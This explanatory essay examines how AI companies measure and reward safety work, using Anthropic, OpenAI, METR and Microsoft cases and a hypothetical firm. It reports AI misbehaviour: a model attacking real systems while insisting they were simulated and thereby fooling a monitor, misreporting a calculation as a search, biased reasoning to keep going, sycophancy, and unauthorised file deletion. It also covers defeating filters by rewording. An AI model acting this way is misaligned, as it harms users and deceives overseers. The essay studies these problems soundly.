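Incident counts can rise because a company is looking harder for incidents, as Anthropic's did in August. Medicine has clearer figures on the size of this effect. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of earlier studies, compared how often hospitals found vein clots in patients with severe head injuries. The rate was 5.5% where doctors tested only patients who seemed to need it, 15.1% where every patient had a scan on the seventh day, and 20.7% where patients had scans twice a week. A ranking by recorded clots would have put the hospital that scanned most often last. Each routine scanning schedule was used in only one group of patients, though, so other differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap.

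Reporting rules can have an even larger effect. NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child exploitation, received 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. It attributes the increase to a 2024 law that widened what platforms must report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the same centre in the first half of 2026, covering child sexual abuse material and other dangers to children. Nobody can tell from that number alone how much of it reflects abuse, the growth of ChatGPT or better detection. The same user or image can also lead to several reports, as OpenAI explained in an earlier account of its figures.

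Companies could make these numbers more useful by also publishing how much they checked. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* recommends that surgeons report what they monitored, how often a problem occurred and how often it didn't. If Larkfield reviews a random 20% of its agents' work one year and finds three incidents, it can estimate a total of 15. If it reviews 60% the next year and finds six, the estimate is ten. The count has doubled but the estimated total has fallen by a third, although estimates from so few cases are very rough.

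Larkfield also needs to know how many incidents its reviewers miss in the work they do examine. To estimate this, it can plant known cases of misbehaviour among the real records without telling the reviewers. If they find 40 of 50 planted cases, they are catching about 80% of such cases, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%.

Anthropic did something similar when it ran its monitors on the records of its hacking-test incidents. The monitor that checks agents' work afterwards flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor had treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Counting incidents would not have revealed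 this weakness. But engineers can only plant the kinds of failure they have already seen or imagined, so a high score is weak evidence that a monitor will catch new kinds.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. If one of Larkfield's filters blocks 95% of attempts, someone who tries 20 wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20), assuming the attempts are independent. That person can then reuse the successful wording or post it online. The rule of three fails here because it assumes independent trials, whereas one discovery can turn a near-zero failure rate into thousands of failures in a day. The misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same weakness, since they cover only attackers who don't adapt.

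A team's results are also hard to compare over time because attackers adapt, so recall can fall even if the engineers do good work. The best remedy is to keep attacking the safeguard with new methods, as Anthropic does with its bug bounty and automated system. Larkfield could also record how much effort a successful attack takes. If skilled testers needed two days to defeat the filter last year and need three weeks now, its engineers have made progress even though the testers still succeed. This doesn't measure how many real attackers succeed, because some will be more patient than the testers and others will copy a published method.

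### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently when something in a test suggests that the situation isn't real. The usual worry is that it will behave better, but Anthropic found that it can also behave worse. In a simulated version of Anthropic's hacking-test incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 did not write in any of its harmful runs that it believed both the computer systems and the people were real. The two newer models did severe harm only when they correctly described the environment as simulated.

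Anthropic therefore can't tell from these percentages how often the models would attack a real company. It can't dismiss the results either, because Mythos 5 did attack real systems while insisting that they were simulated.

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem by building tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and removed identifying details. They deleted the old model's last answer, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the bad answers. After the release, they compared their predictions with the new model's behaviour in real use.

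Simulating deployment made the tests much harder to recognise, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour before looking at the real figures. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they were closer for 11 of the 20. They did better on larger changes, which matter more, and were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by at least half. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000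 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur 50 times in 10 million messages. The main experiments excluded the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent, so they are weak evidence about those products. In a separate experiment, OpenAI replayed 120,000 records of its own employees' work with coding agents and used another model to imitate the files and tools. A program used to tell the simulated records from real ones did little better than chance. But customers may use the agents quite differently from OpenAI's staff.

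### Credit shared between teams

Several teams usually contribute to a safety improvement, and sometimes none of them was aiming for it. After the hacking-test incidents, Anthropic began measuring biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with a task. Its newest models did this less than earlier ones, although the company had not been tracking the behaviour closely when it trained them. Anthropic suspects that repairs to its practice tasks and new alignment training both helped, so the people who repaired the tasks, the reviewers who flagged them and the alignment researchers could all reasonably claim some of the credit.

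A company can test such claims by training two versions of a model that differ in one respect. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same point, scored about 4.1. The difference between the two versions is good evidence that the extra tasks helped.

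An earlier comparison had led Anthropic to the opposite decision. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained one version with some of these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. Repeating each training run several times might have shown whether the gap was real, but even training a large model twice is expensive.

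Comparisons like these still can't divide the credit between safeguards that overlap. Suppose 1,000 people attack one of Larkfield's products. Safety training alone would stop 900 of them, and so would a filter alone. Together they stop 990, because the filter catches 90 of the 100 that get past the training. Removing the filter would let 90 more attacks succeed, so by that test the filter gets credit for 90. If Larkfield had added the filter before the training, the filter would have got credit for 900. Larkfield could credit each safeguard with 495, but an even split is only a convention.

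### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Some safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, partly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models a capability score calculated from tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark correlated with their capability ranking.

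MT-Bench, which many people used to test alignment with human preferences, had a 79% correlation with capability, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% between the individual capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, while others had weak or negative correlations. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models or newer benchmarks.

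An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable model gives fewer dangerous medical answers because it knows more medicine, patients are safer, but the safety team shouldn't get credit for that. Suppose Larkfield's new model scores 85 on a safety benchmark, up from 78, and that, judging by other developers' results, a model this capable would normally score 84. The safety team may have contributed closer to one point than seven.

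Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of safety benchmarks report this correlation. That would make it harder for a company to present an ordinary gain in capability as safety progress, but a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful. Showing that requires comparing test results with real use, as Williams and colleagues did in 2026 for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in its safety reports. They looked at 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between models. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven cases, while replaying ordinary conversations did so in 12. The difficult prompts may still be good at showing how a model behaves under pressure.

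### Outside review and the survey of 16 employees

An outside reviewer can notice that evidence is weak when a company's own staff have become used to it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

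METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that an employee survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was an alarming 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of them had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually before reporting this result. METR (2026) had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no. The survey's wording may also have influenced participants,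 because a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. For future surveys, it recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also noted that AI could greatly speed up AI research without replacing every researcher, which Anthropic's argument had left out.

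The review improved the public record, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the missing answer. But METR published it in May, too late to affect the model's release. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way and removed nothing from the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several developers, none of which had a right of approval. METR still cautioned that it had not designed that pilot to provide robust accountability.

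Reviews also depend on someone asking for them. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. For the hacking-test incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to a wide range of records for at least eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information. Even with that access, a reviewer can't measure a rare harm that the company's records don't contain. Reviewers are most useful for checking whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence.

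### Product results that are also hard to measure

Many product results are arguably just as hard to measure as safety results. A month-long experiment can show whether a chattier assistant brings users back, but not whether they will still trust it in three years. Retention might rise because the assistant flatters people or encourages them to depend on it. Several teams also share the credit for a successful product.

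Some safety results are easy to measure. If Larkfield's model needlessly refuses 3% of users, its engineers need only about 1,600 users per group to test whether a change has halved that rate, far fewer than the product team needs for its retention experiment. Common, visible effects are easier to measure than rare, hidden or delayed ones, and safety and product teams both have some of each.

Product teams can usually check their short-term measures against later results. Larkfield can look at thousands of customers to see whether retention after a month predicts who renews a year later. It can't check in the same way whether near misses predict catastrophes, because it has had no catastrophes to compare them with.

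## How measurable product goals compete with safety work

A manager can count returning users within a month, but an attack an engineer prevented may never appear in any record. This affects how engineers spend their time, because bonuses, promotions and praise tend to go to results that managers can see. The effect is probably strongest on people who do both product and safety work, such as embedded engineers, champions, and the product engineers who decide what an agent may do without asking.

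### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

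A simple version of the model has an engineer at Larkfield who divides their effort between product work, *e*₁, and safety work, *e*₂. The engineer gains *b*₁ for each unit of product effort and *b*₂ for each unit of safety effort. These gains can be money, but also praise or a better chance of promotion. The effort costs the engineer

½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *g* *e*₁*e*₂

Because of the squares, each task becomes more tiring the more of it the engineer does. The number *g* measures how strongly work on one task makes the other harder, for instance by using up the same hours. At *g* = 0 the tasks don't interfere with each other, and at *g* = 1 they compete completely.

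The engineer adds effort to each task until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

*b*₁ = *e*₁ + *g* *e*₂

*b*₂ = *e*₂ + *g* *e*₁

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the effort spent on safety:

*e*₂ = (*b*₂ − *g* *b*₁)/(1 − *g*²)

The reward for product work has a minus sign in this formula. The table shows what happens as Larkfield raises that reward while *g* is 0.5 and the reward for safety stays at 0.4.

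| Reward for product work | Product effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

Raising the product reward from 0.6 to 0.8 ends the engineer's safety work, even though nobody has reduced the reward for it. Product effort rises by half, so a manager who tracks only the product would consider the new bonus a great success. These numbers are invented. In practice, the engineer may run a test once instead of three times and may not notice making a choice.

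The effect is strongest when any attention given to one task is taken from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder who renovates a house. The owner could pay a bonus for finishing on time but has no way to measure care or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus, even if finishing on time is easy to measure.

### Bonuses, separate jobs and rules

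Larkfield could respond by paying more for safety. With the product reward at 0.8, raising the safety reward from 0.4 to 0.5 would bring safety effort back to 0.13. But the company can only pay for what it can measure, and a bonus based on a poor measure depends partly on luck, so workers who dislike risk want extra pay to accept it. In the model, that extra pay grows with the square of the reward, so this raise increases it by 56%. The extra pay also grows with the amount of luck in the measure, which is large for rare harms. If Larkfield based the bonus on avoiding major incidents, and the chance of one was 5% a year, an engineer who did nothing to prevent one would still collect the bonus in 19 years out of 20.

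A weaker product bonus avoids this problem. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to Larkfield, which can measure product effort perfectly but can't measure safety effort at all. The 0.4 must then come from the engineer's own commitment. If only the product mattered, the best product bonus would be 1. With both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula subtracts *g* times the value of safety effort, which leaves 0.5. The best product bonus therefore depends on the value of safety effort, even though Larkfield can't measure that effort.

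Separating the jobs lets a company keep strong bonuses for product staff. In the model, the employer does best by giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to another. At Larkfield, product engineers could earn bonuses for retention while safety engineers received a fixed salary. This result supports having a central safety team, but the model deliberately leaves out any benefit of one person doing related tasks together, which is the main reason for embedding engineers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated, since a factory worker can always work faster by taking less care. Similarly, a product engineer who gives a coding agent access to all of a user's files has made a safety decision.

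Employers can also use rules in place of pay. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict more rules of this kind where performance is hard to measure. A company that can't tell how carefully its engineers tested an agent can still require them to run a particular test before releasing it.

Some evidence supports the general idea, though it doesn't come from safety work. In the US electronics industry, companies tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern, but they developed it with such findings in mind, so the match is weaker support than a successful forecast would be.

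### What the model leaves out

Many safety engineers care about preventing harm even when they aren't paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that people will do some work on a fixed wage. Their model doesn't cover whether years of strong product bonuses would weaken that commitment, or whether committed people choose employers who share it.

According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that several employees had turned down offers from Meta, and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which money couldn't buy. Figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire give only modest support to the idea that the mission keeps people at Anthropic. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78%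 at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff also had shares in a company whose value was rising quickly, which gave them a good reason to stay whether or not they cared about the mission.

A large product bonus may also outweigh an engineer's commitment to safety. An engineer who values safety effort at 0.4 still does none of it once the product reward reaches 0.8. Recruiting people who care about safety helps most if the company also keeps its other rewards moderate.

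### Why prevention loses out over time

The two-task model describes a single choice, but neglecting prevention often looks like a good decision at first. Repenning and Sterman studied how this happens, using case studies of improvement programmes in several industries and simulation models of how such programmes succeed or fail.

Researchers have described a "capability trap", in which a team falls behind and its manager demands more output, so people skip maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises at first, because equipment and skills take time to deteriorate, and the manager concludes that the pressure worked. When results get worse, the manager applies more pressure. One of their cases was the chemical company Du Pont, which spent more on maintenance than leading competitors but kept its plants running for less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that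 they had little time to prevent them.

Suppose three of Larkfield's nine safeguard engineers look for new attacks, while the other six connect classifiers to new features. Before a busy quarter, the company moves the three to feature work, which immediately raises the team's capacity for features by half. The classifier's recall falls by only two percentage points a month, from 95% to 89% by the end of the quarter, and nobody measures it because the engineers who did have been reassigned. After six months, recall is 83%, and the classifier misses 17 of every 100 harmful conversations instead of five. All nine engineers are then busy with incidents, so it is hard to move anyone back to prevention.

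Case studies show how a trap works but not how common it is. The trap may be worse in safety engineering than in a factory, because a missed attack is harder to notice than a broken pump.

### The ChatGPT sycophancy update

OpenAI has described a case in which it gave user metrics more weight than the doubts of its own testers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

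OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

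Before the launch, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. The company also ran a small A/B test with users, which compares two versions of a product. Such tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the chatbot, and the results suggested that people liked the new version.

Some of the experts who test each model by hand thought this model's behaviour felt slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and according to OpenAI the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

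OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good numbers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Its account does not name the person who decided. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

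*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details that OpenAI left out. Four employees said that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. Three said that the team responsible for tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the chatbot's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the testers had not explicitly flagged the problem, unless the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the launch process missed a problem that a team inside the company already knew about.

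An A/B test can also miss a serious effect on a small group, even if the users in the test are typical. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 people, that would be seven. If a flattering model made all seven much worse but pleased most of the others, the average rating would still rise. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.07% of them would be 350,000 people.

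After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. Indirect measures or testers' impressions would be enough evidence, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model earlier. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model was not always honest with users, is consistent with that promise.

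### Engagement goals after the rollback

Growth and safety still conflicted after the rollback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned users to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman complained that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside psychiatrists and researchers found it safer, though it was still weak at recognising harmful patterns over a long conversation. But some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set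 a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. This is reasonable, since people tend to stop using a product that doesn't help them. The 5% goal doesn't show that OpenAI weakened any protection, and the memo may have included safety goals that the reporters didn't mention.

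However, OpenAI had evidence that frequent use is not always a good sign. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful. But a rising return rate could reflect satisfied customers, dependent ones or both, and a team judged on that rate has little reason to investigate the cause.

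The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or how much the April update contributed, since the update was available for only a few days. OpenAI could easily have missed such crises at the time, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

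### What customers complain about

Customer feedback, like engagement goals, tends to encourage companies to block fewer requests. Customers notice immediately when a harmless request is blocked and can complain, but someone who gets help with a scam has no reason to report it, and the victim may not know that an AI model was involved.

Suppose the classifier on Larkfield's chat app wrongly blocks 10,000 conversations a day and one affected user in a hundred complains. It also misses five of the day's 100 harmful conversations. The chat app's director asks for a looser setting, with these results:

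| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations blocked | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Complaints about blocks | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 15 |
| Complaints about missed harm | 0 | 0 |

Judged only by complaints, the change is an obvious improvement. This can happen even if everyone at Larkfield takes care over safety. A launch manager like Anthropic's, who weighs attacks stopped against wrongful blocks, delay and computing cost, will hear from customers about the blocks, delay and cost but not about the attacks.

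Delays are also more visible than the harm they prevent. Business customers notice when a filter slows every reply or when a company postpones a model they were expecting. Some users threatened to switch to a competitor when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The people whom the model's faults would have harmed will never know that the delay protected them, so they cannot thank the company.

Customers report harms they can see. After the April update, users began mocking ChatGPT's flattery straight away, and their complaints helped expose a problem the A/B test had missed. Relatives have also sued over deaths. But complaints come mostly from people who see the conversation or find it later, and they are much less likely when the user wants the harmful answer and the victim is a stranger.

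Larkfield could partly correct this imbalance by giving the product director an estimate of missed harm next to each count of complaints. It could also make it easier for people who aren't customers, such as scam victims and security researchers, to report problems. These reports would still be fewer than the complaints about wrongful blocks, so managers would have to avoid judging how serious a problem is by the number of messages about it.

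### The case that customers pay for safety

Safety can also help to sell a product. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that Anthropic's safety work leads to commercial success because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Amodei has an interest in saying this, but it's plausible. A bank that lets an agent change its records will pay for one that stays within its permissions, and may drop a supplier after one serious accident.

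This argument is strongest for harms to the customer. The same bank has much less reason to pay for filters that stop strangers from getting help with a biological weapon, particularly if the filters sometimes block its own staff. Businesses also objected when Anthropic required them to let it keep 30 days of data to look for misuse. The newsletter thezvi lists that requirement among the reasons for a weaker third quarter in 2026, along with models that users found disappointing. Revenue still grew by 45% in three months, so the requirement can't have driven most customers away. It is unclear how much the requirement cost Anthropic, because several things went wrong in the same quarter.

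Customer demand can therefore fund a lot of work on reliability, security and obedience. A company would need to support the protection of people who aren't party to the contract in some other way, which could include staff pay, release rules or limits on failures.

### Safety targets in pay

Microsoft has tried the most direct remedy, tying executives' pay to the work, though for cybersecurity rather than AI safety. In April 2024 a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email accounts. The next month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of their annual bonuses from the following financial year.

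Security can be a small factor in an executive's total pay. If it makes up a third of individual performance, and individual performance decides 30% of the bonus, security decides 10% of the bonus, which may be much smaller than the stock awards. In the year to June 2024, before the new rule linking pay to security took effect, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a lower bonus because of the company's security failures. The board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. Nadella's total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it was stock.

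The later evidence is mixed. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that five of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on 11 more. These objectives mostly measure work done. In July 2025 hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, broke into many organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier repair had not fully fixed. The incident doesn't show that the pay rule failed, because the code was older than the rule and nobody knows how many attacks Microsoft would have suffered without it. A board deciding on a bonus can therefore learn little from one year's incidents.

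Pay targets may still be a useful signal, because staff have a reason to believe that security matters when their executives lose money over it. A board can also use its judgement to reward someone who exposed a problem, whereas a formula based on the number of incidents would penalise that person.

### Pay in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has an unusually strong formal commitment to the public interest. Its prospectus for going public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that this commitment could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

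The pay arrangements reported from the prospectus don't directly reflect that commitment. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that most of the executives' target pay is equity they receive over time, which is meant to keep them at the company and align their interests with long-term shareholder value. Awards made in 2026 also have a performance condition tied to the stock market listing taking effect. None of the conditions described in press accounts of the filing depends on a safety result.

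Anthropic's directors could still consider safety in decisions about executive pay. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that oversees this pay, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so he could tell the pay committee about a safety failure. The chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receives a fixed annual fee, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice for a job whose results are hard to measure.

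Nearly everyone at Anthropic now owns shares and so has an interest in its market value. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts employees' combined equity at an estimated $232 billion. If postponing a model lowered the share price by 1%, they would lose about $2.3 billion on paper. Legal experts told NPR that this pressure could affect whether the company delays a risky model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said founders and employees could ally against Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over safety.

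Shares can also give employees who must wait years for them a reason to be careful, because a serious accident could cost shareholders far more than a two-month delay. But the share price reflects only harm that investors expect the company to pay for. Anthropic's founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. This reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, though a founder who wants to fund good causes may still want it to rise.

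Executive pay is weak evidence of what an engineer gains by fixing a classifier instead of launching a feature. That depends on managers' reviews and promotion decisions, which a company doesn't have to describe in its prospectus.

### Thresholds that growth cannot offset

Unlike a combined score, a release threshold is a minimum standard that a model or product must meet however good its other results are. Suppose Larkfield has two versions of its coding agent. Version A raises retention by 1% and deletes files without permission in one of every 20,000 tasks. Version B raises retention by 6% and deletes files without permission in four of every 20,000.

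If Larkfield awards a point for each percentage point of retention and subtracts one for each deletion per 10,000 tasks, A scores 0.5 and B scores 4, even though B deletes files four times as often. If Larkfield instead allows at most one deletion per 10,000 tasks, B can't launch until its engineers reduce its deletion rate.

In the two-task model, a threshold is like a rule that the engineer must put at least 0.13 units of effort into safety. Even with the product reward at 0.8, this keeps safety effort from falling to zero and lowers product effort only from 0.80 to about 0.73. The product team must meet the threshold before it can launch, so its own director has a reason to give the engineer time for safety work.

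A threshold gives a team no reason to do better than the minimum, and a team under pressure may train the model to pass the particular test. A threshold also requires a measurable result. OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions helps because it covers problems that nobody has built a test for, but it leaves more room for argument on launch day. How firm a threshold is also depends on who can change it. If the chief executive can raise the limit from one deletion to two the week before a launch, the company can still trade safety for growth.

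### Error budgets

Google's reliability engineers faced a similar conflict between releasing new features and keeping services stable, and settled much of it with error budgets. A team first agrees how often its service may fail. If the target is to work 99.9% of the time, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers can release features as they like while some of the budget is left. Under an example policy Google has published, a team whose service has used up its budget over four weeks stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

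With an error budget, nobody has to win an argument about each launch. Making features reliable helps developers reach their product goals, because it lets them keep releasing new ones. The budget also protects developers from excessive caution, because a service that never fails may be changing too slowly.

Larkfield could give its coding agent a budget of 20 unauthorised actions a month, counting only minor ones that users can reverse. If the agent reached 20 on the twelfth day, the team would stop adding features and work on the permission system. Larkfield could set a separate budget for wrongful blocks, so that customers' complaints would count up to an agreed limit. If the safeguards team used up that budget, it would have to fix its classifier before making it stricter.

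The budget works less well when failures are hard to find. If the product team reviewed only half of the agent's work, it would find about ten of the 20 failures and could continue working. The count should therefore come from a random sample that people outside the team choose and review. The budget also has to change with the number of tasks, or a popular product would face a freeze because more people were using it.

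An error budget makes no sense for catastrophic harm, because Larkfield would learn only after the disaster that it had used up the budget. It could instead set budgets for warning signs, such as the number of days a biological weapons filter may be off on any route to the model. As under an error budget, Anthropic's freeze on training environments in April 2026 stopped new work while staff repaired the system, but the company has not described any limit agreed in advance that triggered the freeze. With such a limit, the people who find a problem would not also have to persuade their managers to stop work.
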